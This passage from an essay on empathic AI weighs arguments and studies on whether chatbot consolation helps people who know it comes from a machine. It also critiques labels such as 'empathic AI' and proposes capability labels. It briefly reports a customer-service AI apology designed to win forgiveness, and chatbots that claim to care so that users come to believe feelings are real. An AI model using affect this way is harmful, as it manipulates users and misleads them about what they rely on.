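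The same seems true of empathy. Suppose the woman could choose between her friend and an actor who would comfort her equally well, and she would never discover that he was acting. Almost anyone would choose the friend. He wouldn't make her feel any better than the actor would, so she must value his concern for its own sake. Someone who secretly swapped him for the actor would therefore take something from her, even if she never noticed.

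This is a strong argument against the idea that only the feeling matters, but a weaker one against chatbots, because a woman who knows she is typing to a program is not out of touch with reality in Nozick's sense. People cry over novels without believing the characters are real, which is why Inzlicht and his co-authors compare chatbots to television characters. She also doesn't lose her friend's concern by using a chatbot while he is asleep, but she does lose something if it gradually takes his place, even if she knows all along what it is.

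### The placebo argument

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares AI's consoling words to a placebo, a treatment such as a sugar pill that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI. Applied to a chatbot, the comparison suggests the following argument:

1. Consoling words help because the recipient believes that someone cares about her.
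2. When a machine produces the words, that belief is false.
3. It is wrong to give someone a benefit by causing her to believe something false, even if the benefit is real.
4. Therefore, the benefit doesn't justify using a machine to console her.

The third step is plausible but open to dispute. The Incidental Economist's *Placebos, deception, and cost-effectiveness* describes an objection by Foddy, who thinks a doctor may sometimes give a deceptive placebo in good faith when no better treatment exists. The same argument could apply to a chatbot for a housebound man with nobody to talk to. But the doctor in Foddy's example has examined the patient and considered the alternatives. A company selling a companion app has usually done neither, and it earns money from the user's belief that the empathy is real.

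The first step is open to experiment. Let *H* be how much people improve when they believe a human is replying, *M* how much they improve when they know a machine is, and *W* how much they improve by writing about their troubles with no reply. If the replies are the same in both cases, the share of their benefit that depends on believing in a human is

(*H* − *M*) / (*H* − *W*).

Suppose stress falls by 10 points when people believe they are talking to a human, 8 when they know it is a machine, and 5 when they only write. The supposed human then adds 5 points over writing alone, and 2 of those 5, or 40%, depend on the belief that the partner is human. That share would be 100% for a pure placebo in Thornton's sense and close to zero for a breathing exercise that works whoever suggests it.

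### What if people know and still benefit?

Hu (2026) carried out part of this experiment in *Emotional Support through AI*. All 279 participants vented their feelings and received replies written by an AI, but some believed a human was helping. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. If the groups were equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also had no group that vented without receiving a reply, so some of the relief may have come from venting.

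The Manchester studies support the same conclusion. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the messages, but many guessed correctly. In the studies where the models' messages seemed more supportive, people who guessed correctly benefited no less than those who didn't. Guessing is a weaker test than being told, since a person who guesses may still have doubts.

Shi and colleagues told people before the conversation whether their partner was an AI or a human. Some of the 944 participants got the kind of partner they had chosen, and others did not. Between 63% and 76% of the people surveyed had chosen the AI, whereas participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments mostly chose humans. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because a live conversation with a stranger made people worry more about being judged. Participants who chose an AI and got one rated its empathy 0.72 points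 higher than similar participants rated a human's. Those who had wanted a human found the AI no more empathic than a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied with it.

A language model scored the AI's side of the conversation as equally empathic in both cases, so the difference lay in the participants. This resembles a placebo effect, in which the same pill works better for people who want it. However, participants chose their own conversation partners, so those who chose the AI may have differed in other ways, such as how much they feared being judged.

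On this evidence, people who know they are talking to a machine can still benefit, at least for a while. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on deceiving them, so the placebo argument fails there. Even placebos sometimes work on patients who know what they are taking, and few people object to a doctor who offers one openly. Inzlicht and his co-authors likewise praise empathic AI, but call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy it without telling users.

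But a user who knows that she is talking to an AI may still believe, after months of affectionate messages, that it has grown fond of her. *Triadic relations in healthcare* describes the experiment in which people who were told that a chatbot had a caring design found it more empathetic, trustworthy and effective, although they knew it was a chatbot. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) describes an argument by Marchegiani that such false beliefs are the central problem, whether or not a designer intended to deceive anyone. If so, telling users that they are talking to an AI is not enough when the AI also writes "I really care about you".

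Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the tools cause harm. The French participants chose their own AI tools and knew what they were using, but they still became lonelier.

### Does it cheapen the real thing?

In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett object to AI's condolences even when users know they come from an AI. They call such condolences "fake empathy" because they hold that current AI neither understands nor shares our feelings. They worry most about what happens to our idea of empathy if we treat it as an engineering problem. For example, a program might comfort patients because their doctors have a poor bedside manner, or calm people who complain because training staff to do it is expensive. Empathy then becomes "a commodity to be purchased from tech companies", and people may forget that it was ever a way of connecting with each other.

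People have long paid for comfort, and we don't usually think that therapists make friendship less valuable. But a therapist can care about the clients she charges, whereas a company could sell a chatbot's sympathy without anyone caring. The more practical danger is that a hospital that buys such a program will see less need to give its nurses time to sit with patients. Experiments on people who receive single messages couldn't detect that effect.

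Landes and Everett would rather use AI to train people. A model could play a patient for a student nurse, or ask her questions that make her think about a patient's point of view. They argue that any empathy she developed would be genuine even if the model's part was fake, just as five dollars is worth five dollars however you got it. Kumar and colleagues' coaching experiment shows the promise of this idea and its main difficulty, because the coaching improved people's words but probably not their feelings. Landes and Everett acknowledge the risk that training will teach people to say the right things without forming a real connection.

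### What the words suggest

The phrase "fake empathy" is misleading because it suggests that somebody is pretending and that the model lacks every component of empathy, including the ability to work out what someone regrets. The more common phrases mislead in other ways.

| Phrase | What it can accurately describe | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Empathic AI" | A system with some capacity that belongs to empathy | That it has the others too, and is on the user's side |
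| "Expressions of empathy" | Words that display understanding, shared feeling or care | That there is empathy behind the words |
| "Perceived empathy" | A judge's rating of a reply | That the judge detected something that was there, or was the person in need |

"Empathic AI" is the most misleading of the three. In customer service, researchers have counted an AI's apology, "I know you must think I am stupid", as an empathic response, though it is meant to get customers to forgive the AI's mistakes. A customer who reads that the system is empathic is unlikely to expect its empathy to serve the company.

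Inzlicht and his co-authors chose "expressions of empathy" as a more neutral phrase, although they kept "empathic AI" in their title. The phrase directs attention to the words, but it still hints at an inner state, just as an expression of regret normally comes from someone who regrets something. "Perceived empathy" is better for reporting experiments, provided that the writer says who perceived it. The headline "ChatGPT is more empathic than doctors" could lead readers to several false conclusions. A writer could prevent most of them by saying that clinicians rated ChatGPT's written answers higher for empathy than those of doctors on Reddit.

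### Naming the capabilities

In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Jana Schaich Borg and Hannah Read propose that developers, who have to decide what to build, stop asking whether a system has true empathy and instead list the capabilities its job requires. The paper distinguishes seventeen possible requirements, including knowing what a person perceives, feeling something in response, having the right motive and communicating successfully.

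One of their medical examples is an assistant for elderly or disabled people. Suppose it has to guide a disoriented man home from a walk around the block. It needs to detect whether he has noticed the traffic lights and can hear its instructions. It should accurately judge what he believes and how frightened he is, and it must phrase its guidance so that he will accept it. It doesn't need to be frightened with him or to be conscious. It might work better if it imitated concern, with a remark such as "I just really want to make sure you stay healthy!", but some users might find that annoying or eerie.

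Long-term care might require a system with real feelings for the patient. Schaich Borg and Read point out that nobody knows how to build one, or whether anyone ever will. Yet developers already build assistants that appear to have those feelings, and some users believe the feelings are real.

Schaich Borg and Read therefore suggest labels, similar to the nutrition labels on food, that list which capabilities a system has and which it lacks. The man's daughter might read on his assistant's label that it tracks his location and estimates his mood, and that its remarks about caring are imitation. She would learn much more from this than from the word "empathic". The label might not help the man himself, since a person with dementia may not understand that his companion isn't alive, and may make sacrifices for it as he would for a friend.
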